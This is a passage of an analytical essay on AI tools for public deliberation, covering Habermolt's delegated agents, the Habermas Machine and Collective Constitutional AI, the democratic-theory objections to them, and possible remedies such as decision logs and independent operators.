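A user's agent first interviews them and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its notes to be sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements from all the agents. The Schulze method determines the winning statement from these rankings. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation after it interviews them about the topic.

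This saves people a lot of time, and it could give a voice to those who would never attend a meeting. It also requires the builders to decide how the agent conducts interviews, what it saves, which deliberations it joins and how it turns notes into an opinion.

Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each deliberation were, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike, averaging 0.745, than those that followed an interview on the topic, which averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747.

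Agents with longer notes about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Low and colleagues suggest that language models fall back on their own default view of a topic. The comparison between opinions written with and without an interview is suggestive, but only 33 opinions followed an interview, and users who ask for one may have stronger or more unusual views. A better test would be to interview a random sample of users on topics where their agents had already given an opinion, then compare the opinions from before and after the interview.

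If the agents share a default view, the Schulze method can't correct for it, because its independence of clones applies to copied statements, not to near-identical voters. Fifty agents with the same default opinion cast fifty votes for it, and the result looks like a broad consensus among their users.

### Ranking statements that nobody has compared

Agents join Habermolt at different times, so some statements arrive late. The software inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, which Low and colleagues call an unbiased starting position, and picks the winner again.

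Placing a new statement in the middle of existing rankings can give it an advantage. Suppose three agents have ranked three statements as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A fourth agent proposes D, and the software puts D second in each ranking. D now beats A, B and C by two votes to one among those three agents, although none of them has compared D with anything. If the fourth agent ranks D first, D wins.

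Agents can move D up or down when they next visit the deliberation. But Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking for each agent in each deliberation, which suggests that agents seldom revised their rankings, unless the software overwrites old ones. The problem is most likely to arise in evenly divided groups. If most agents had preferred A to both B and C, D would have started below A in most rankings.

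Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's procedure with nine other ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models acted as judges. They estimated how often each user's agent would prefer a method's statement to one that a single model had written from a plain prompt, and rated from 1 to 5 how readily a policymaker could act on it. Four of the methods show the main differences:

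| Method | Preferred to the plain statement (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Ease of acting on it (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain prompt | 50% / 50%, by definition | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's procedure, with the Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings, with Bradley-Terry scores | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |

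The last two rows compare two aggregation rules on the same rankings. In these deliberations, changing the rule made a difference of only about five percentage points with either judge. Prompting a single model to be specific had a much larger effect on how easily someone could act on the statement.

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, because a specific statement commits people to details that some of them reject. That is plausible, but the judges disagreed sharply. The GPT judge estimated that agents would prefer the specific statement only 26% of the time, while the Claude judge estimated 87%. Until the users themselves rate the statements, we can't tell which judge is more accurate. Habermolt's own statements also had an advantage unrelated to the voting rule, since agents had written and ranked them over several weeks.

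### Corrections that few people make

Users can edit anything their agent has produced, including its notes, opinions and rankings. A weekly email directs them to the recent action that a language model picks as most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, or they may never have read it. The difference matters because the builders rely on corrections to catch misrepresentation. Showing a random sample of users what their agents had written, and asking whether they agreed with it, would help determine which explanation is right.

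When a user corrects the agent's notes, the correction affects only what the agent writes afterward. Opinions it has already submitted in similar deliberations stay the same until the user finds and changes each one, which takes more work for users who have delegated more deliberations.

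## Arguments from democratic theory about who may choose

Recounts and experiments can show that a builder's choice changed a result, but not whether the builder had any right to make that choice. That question belongs to democratic theory, the part of political philosophy that studies when some people may decide things for others. Critics of AI consensus tools have used it to ask whether any procedure is neutral, whether agreement is a good goal, whether builders should have so much power, and whether an endorsement shows what an informed public would want.

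### If no procedure is neutral

Revel and Pénigaud argue against letting these tools make binding decisions. Their case has roughly this structure:

1. A group has no collective will apart from the procedures that represent it.
2. So no result has authority merely because it reads that will correctly.
3. A result can still bind people if they understand the procedure, share control of it equally and can hold someone responsible for it.
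4. Elections can meet these conditions, but tools built on language models can't.
5. The tools should therefore guide decisions and not make them.

They support the first premise partly by noting that sensible voting rules can pick different winners and that the setting affects what people say. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public vote makes them answer for their choice. The two may give different results, and neither result has a better claim to be what the voters really want. The Collective Dialogues team met the same difficulty when support for its policies rose after people had rated the separate clauses.

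The first premise applies to elections as much as to AI tools, so it can't show on its own that the tools shouldn't bind anyone. Revel and Pénigaud see this, and ask why a government shouldn't replace voting with an AI process that captures people's views in more detail. Their answer depends on the third and fourth premises. Everyone can understand how "one person, one vote" works and see that everyone else understands it too, but nobody can see how much weight a language model gave to one person's paragraph. People also can't hold the model accountable for a decision as they can a judge or a minister, because it will produce a plausible justification for almost anything.

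That contrast is a matter of degree. Few voters could explain the Schulze method's chains of victories, yet organisations such as Debian use it. Anyone with the votes can recompute a Polis score. The fourth premise applies much better to the Habermas Machine's simulated election than to the participants' own vote.

Revel and Pénigaud deny that the first premise makes every procedure as good as any other. They say a "reasonable representation" responds to real changes in what people want, interprets those wants in a way that helps citizens reflect on themselves, and is fallible, so nobody should mistake it for the people's own voice.

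Some procedures fail these tests. A model that wrote the same sentence about medical advice regardless of what people told it would represent nobody. The 2022 forerunner of the Habermas Machine passed a version of the first test, because people whose opinions the model hadn't seen were more likely to disagree with its statement. Habermolt's agents did worse when they wrote nearly identical opinions for different users. The third test depends on how an organisation presents its result. An organisation passes if it says "about 1,000 Americans who follow AI mostly agreed with this list", but not if it says "this is what the public wants".

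Even so, several procedures pass the tests. The Schulze method and Borda counting both respond to changes in people's rankings, and a builder could present either result modestly. The argument doesn't establish who should make the remaining choice between them.

The advice to guide and not bind also works differently in a company than in a state. Revel and Pénigaud adopt Habermas's two-track model of politics. On the first track, people discover problems and form opinions in cafés, unions and online discussions. On the second, parliaments, courts and other official bodies turn some of those opinions into law and have to justify their decisions to the public. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI tools on the first track. But when OpenAI asks people about its chatbot's rules, treating their answers as only a guide leaves the final decision to OpenAI, which citizens can't vote out.

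### If agreement is the wrong goal

A second argument accepts that a tool can find statements people endorse, and denies that this makes the statements democratic:

1. Deliberation has democratic value because citizens give one another reasons and can reopen any conclusion.
2. The Habermas Machine removes the exchange between citizens and searches for a text that they will endorse.
3. So a high level of endorsement doesn't give the text the democratic value of deliberation.

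Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that DeepMind's team misread Habermas, the philosopher it named its machine after. The team wrote that Habermas expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions, yet in a 2022 article he called consensus "unattainable". On Palomo Hernández's reading, an orientation towards agreement means that people try to convince one another and are open to being convinced, instead of forcing their position through. Two neighbours who argue honestly about a new road have therefore deliberated even if they still disagree, but it isn't deliberation when five people all tick "agree" without ever speaking to each other.

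Volpe is more sympathetic in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* He thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but that a consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity.

Some of Palomo Hernández's other objections are weaker. He says that the machine's standard of fairness is utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction, but that describes a formula in the 2022 system, not the Schulze method. His objection about the agenda is stronger. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda, and here the researchers and a language model controlled it. The researchers' seed questions included whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and whether it would be a good idea to "further increase taxes for corporations", where "further" may suggest that taxes have already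 gone up a lot. But Palomo Hernández accepts that writing the questions isn't strictly part of the machine, so a town could use the machine on questions that residents had chosen.

He also objects that the machine can't finish without an agreement. This isn't quite accurate, because participants can still rate the final statement badly, but the ranking always picks a winning statement, even if the whole group dislikes all four drafts. The builders could fix this by adding "none of these" to the ranking. If that option won, the group would learn that it had found no common ground.

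This option wouldn't restore the conversation between participants. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine citizens in separate pods who develop policy by interacting only with the machine. He argues that friction between people is among the most important parts of democracy, because disagreements and emotional reactions show people what others value. He also notes that DeepMind's team didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another.

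Surveys after the experiments fill a small part of this gap. Tessler and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. But people can learn what their opponents think without respecting them more.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández object in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025) that such tools take the politics out of participation, because they deal with people individually and leave out parties, unions and social movements. A union can strike or campaign if the government ignores its demand, but five strangers who endorsed a paragraph online will probably never meet again to press for what it says.

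Oleart and Palomo Hernández take part of their evidence from the European Citizens' Panels, in which randomly chosen Europeans make recommendations to the EU. At a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, which they attended, the organisers gave participants goggles so that they could meet as avatars in a virtual European Commission. The goggles created obstacles for older participants, and the session ran almost entirely on ordinary video calls. The panel's recommendations were very friendly to business, but we can't tell whether the technology influenced them without a similar panel that didn't use it. Most of the objection also applies to citizens' assemblies of any kind, as Oleart and Palomo Hernández recognise, so supporters of those assemblies can't use it against the Habermas Machine alone.

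The best reply comes from the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which Tessler and colleagues take up. A process can hardly offer equal influence, wide participation and careful deliberation at once. A referendum counts every vote equally and includes nearly everyone, but doesn't make anyone study the issue. An online forum lets many people argue, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives a few people equal time to think, but leaves out everyone else. Careful consultation can also be slow. Through public consultation, patients, doctors and advocates improved the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, but it took them twenty years.

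For most people, the realistic alternative to spending fifteen minutes with an AI tool is having no say at all. Assemblies have few places, and Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only 8 to 13% of those invited accept. This is a good reason to use AI tools alongside assemblies, if the tools can include many more people.

Nobody has yet shown that the Habermas Machine can work with large groups, since its experiments used groups of about five. Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. Each table would produce a statement, each cluster of ten tables would combine its statements, and a last round would combine the statements of the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the text at every level, which would make the process easier to check than a single large summary.

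The seating plan would be another design choice. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents use wheelchairs and the organisers seat one at each table. If every table leaves its wheelchair user's concern about kerbs out of its statement, that concern will not reach the later rounds, even though a tenth of the town shares it. Seating some wheelchair users together would reduce the risk, but the organisers would have to know in advance which groups needed this.

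### Power without accountability

A third argument concerns the builders themselves:

1. Whoever sets the procedure partly determines the result.
2. Builders set it because they have the skills or own the tool. The people it affects didn't choose them and can't remove them.
3. In a democracy, those who hold power over others need their authorisation and must answer to them.
4. So builders shouldn't settle these choices alone.

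Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. Revel and Pénigaud fear a form of it in which people defer to an AI that seems wiser than they are. Deferring to the people who build the AI is less worrying in one respect, because a journalist or a court can question an engineer and hold them to their answer.

Pollsters and the organisers of consultations had such power before builders did. Sociologists such as Pierre Bourdieu argued decades ago that pollsters help to shape public opinion by deciding which issues to ask about. The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its experts, priorities and pace, and according to Revel and Pénigaud, assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions they receive. Oleart and Palomo Hernández report that at the European panels, facilitators summarised and categorised what people said, and organisers assembled the proposals for the final vote. The facilitators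 in Collective Dialogues had a similar role when they chose among GPT-4's clauses. If framing and editing disqualified builders, they would also disqualify almost everyone who has run a consultation.

A builder's choices affect more groups than a facilitator's do. A facilitator who dislikes blunt language may soften one group's statements, while another facilitator may prefer bluntness. Across 100 facilitators, many of these differences cancel out, but a reward model that scores blunt drafts too low does so in all 100 groups. However, such a fault is easier to find in a model than in a person, because researchers can give the model the same opinions a thousand times and change one word.

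Builders' choices are also harder to see than a facilitator's as they take effect. People in a room can object as soon as a facilitator skips a point, but they can't see the Habermas Machine eliminate a draft. Builders' choices may be easier to review afterwards, because software can store every draft and score, while a facilitator seldom records every wording considered. Outsiders can use that record only if the software's owner publishes it.

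The essay in Communications of the ACM warns that people who see AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically. Tessler and colleagues worry that people may instead distrust an algorithm even when it does better than a human. An experiment could show which reaction is stronger by giving all participants the same statements and telling half that a person wrote them and half that an AI did.

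If one polling firm words a question badly, a rival can put a better question to a new sample. Outsiders could repeat the Anthropic and CIP vote in the same way, but they couldn't make Anthropic train its models on the resulting list.

The builders of these tools also differ from pollsters and facilitators in their commercial interests. Pollsters and facilitators have paying clients, but Anthropic helped run a vote on rules for its own kind of product. Palomo Hernández suggests that Google benefits from the Habermas Machine even without selling it, because a socially useful example may make AI look less risky and weaken demand for regulation. He doesn't identify a design choice that this interest changed, so the interest is a reason to check the builders' work but not evidence of a fault.

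Independent experts are hard to find in this field. The political theorist Hélène Landemore advised OpenAI's grant programme, though Oleart and Palomo Hernández point out that she has called the companies' incentives "completely misaligned with the common good". Revel has moved to Meta's AI research lab.

Builders can argue that somebody has to make the initial choices. If participants voted on the voting rule, they would need another rule for counting that vote, and then another for choosing that rule. Participants therefore can't approve every part of a procedure in advance, but they can still demand that builders answer for their choices afterwards. Palomo Hernández takes from democratic theory a condition called reflexivity, under which people must be able to challenge anything, including the procedure itself. A group could start with the builder's rule, see which draft would have won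 under another, and ask for a change. The Habermas Machine could make this comparison with little extra computation, since software can apply several rules to the same predicted rankings.

### From endorsement to informed opinion

Readers of these studies might make a fourth argument, in the tools' favour. A cross-section of the public endorsed a statement after a careful process. Such a group endorses what the whole public would want if it had the facts and the time to think, so an informed public would want the statement.

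The second step needs much more support than an endorsement score provides. Deliberative polls are meant to provide it through balanced briefing materials and small-group discussion. Even then, as Revel and Pénigaud note, nobody can attribute the result to the whole population, because most people never had the same discussion.

DeepMind's virtual assembly had a representative sample but no expert testimony. Tessler and colleagues contrast their original design with Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, established in 2016, which hears from diverse experts. Collective Constitutional AI had neither expert testimony nor discussion. People could vote on one another's statements but could not reply to them or ask what they meant.

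Neither project therefore supports the stronger claim on its own, though both produced useful findings about what people think now. The assembly showed which texts groups of British adults endorsed after about fifteen minutes of writing, ranking and criticising. The American vote showed which sentences people who already followed AI agreed with on reading them.

The missing information matters more for some statements than for others. In the invented example of the company and its medical chatbot, nobody told the five participants how often the assistant makes mistakes. Suppose they would accept an assistant that misleads one user in 10,000 but reject one that misleads one in 50. The company can then learn little from their agreement until it knows which rate they had in mind. Expert testimony would be much less likely to change people's views on whether a chatbot should make racist remarks.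 Many principles in the Public constitution are like this, so it is safer to assume that people would still support them once informed than to assume the same of rules on medical advice or reporting crimes.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández cite the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, who holds that democracy owes its legitimacy to popular authorisation and not to the quality of its decisions. On this view, an election has authority even though voters don't have to read a briefing, because every eligible citizen can take part. A defender of quick consultations can't rely on the same argument, because a sample of 200 or 1,000 people has no authority to decide for everyone it left out. A quick consultation of a sample has neither a mandate from voters nor the considered judgement of an informed public.

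A longer discussion wouldn't necessarily bring a group closer to that judgement. Bonds formed over months of meetings can make people care more about one another's interests, but Revel and Pénigaud warn that these bonds can also make people conform.

The Anthropic and CIP team could test how much information and discussion change the results by dividing a new sample at random. Half would vote on the 275 statements immediately, and the other half would first read a briefing and discuss the issues. If nearly the same statements won in both groups, the quick vote would be a good guide to what people think after discussion. If the results differed on medical advice but not on racism, the team would know which principles needed the longer process.

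### Which remedies answer which objection

Builders could adopt several remedies now, but each answers only part of the criticism:

| Remedy | Objection it helps to answer | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Published log of decisions | Participants can't see the builders' choices | Builders still make the choices |
| Standard disclosure form | Builders can leave out awkward facts or claim too much | Nobody has to act on the answers |
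| Participants' approval of the final text | Nobody authorised the wording | The agenda, missing information and people who took no part |
| Independent operator | The company has a stake in the result | The operator's own choices, and what the company does with the result |
| Briefing and discussion before the vote | People endorsed a text without facts or an exchange of reasons | Who selects the experts and the material |

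Anthropic's announcement of its experiment with CIP was already close to a decision log, but it didn't include a reason for each removed statement. Moderators could record these reasons as they worked, so that participants could look up what had happened to their own statements.

A standard form for reporting consultations would make it harder to leave out an inconvenient detail. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. A similar card for a consultation could record who was eligible, what information people received, what share of submissions the moderators removed, and whether the organisers set the cut-off before or after they saw the votes. It could also record whether participants had approved the final wording, which they had not in Collective Constitutional AI.

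Zaghouani proposes a way to get that approval. A random subset of participants would review the draft, the organisers would revise it, and the whole group would vote, with a minimum turnout. People could also challenge individual clauses. In Zaghouani's worked example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 mainly care about access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of those 12 people objects to this wording and chooses a better one from three that the software offers.

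The same proposal includes a collective veto, which would help those 12 people much less. The organisers would have to reconsider only if, for example, a fifth of active participants supported a veto, which would be 40 people if all 200 were active. The final vote should also cover each clause separately, because people may support a policy as a whole but not every part of it, as some did in Collective Dialogues.

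Participants' approval doesn't reduce a company's influence over the earlier stages, but an independent operator could reduce it by choosing the sample, the seed statements and the cut-off before the company saw any votes. CIP only partly played this role, because it edited the final list jointly with Anthropic. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for training and deploying a mediator like theirs.

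The company would still decide whether to use the result. Zaghouani recommends binding contracts that specify how organisations may use a tool's output, and says the tools are inappropriate where participants have no real influence. For a company that has to obey the law and protect its users, a workable contract might require it either to adopt each approved principle or to publish its reason for refusing by a fixed date. OpenAI gave reasons when it rejected proposals about the Model Spec, but it did so voluntarily and after it knew what people had asked for.
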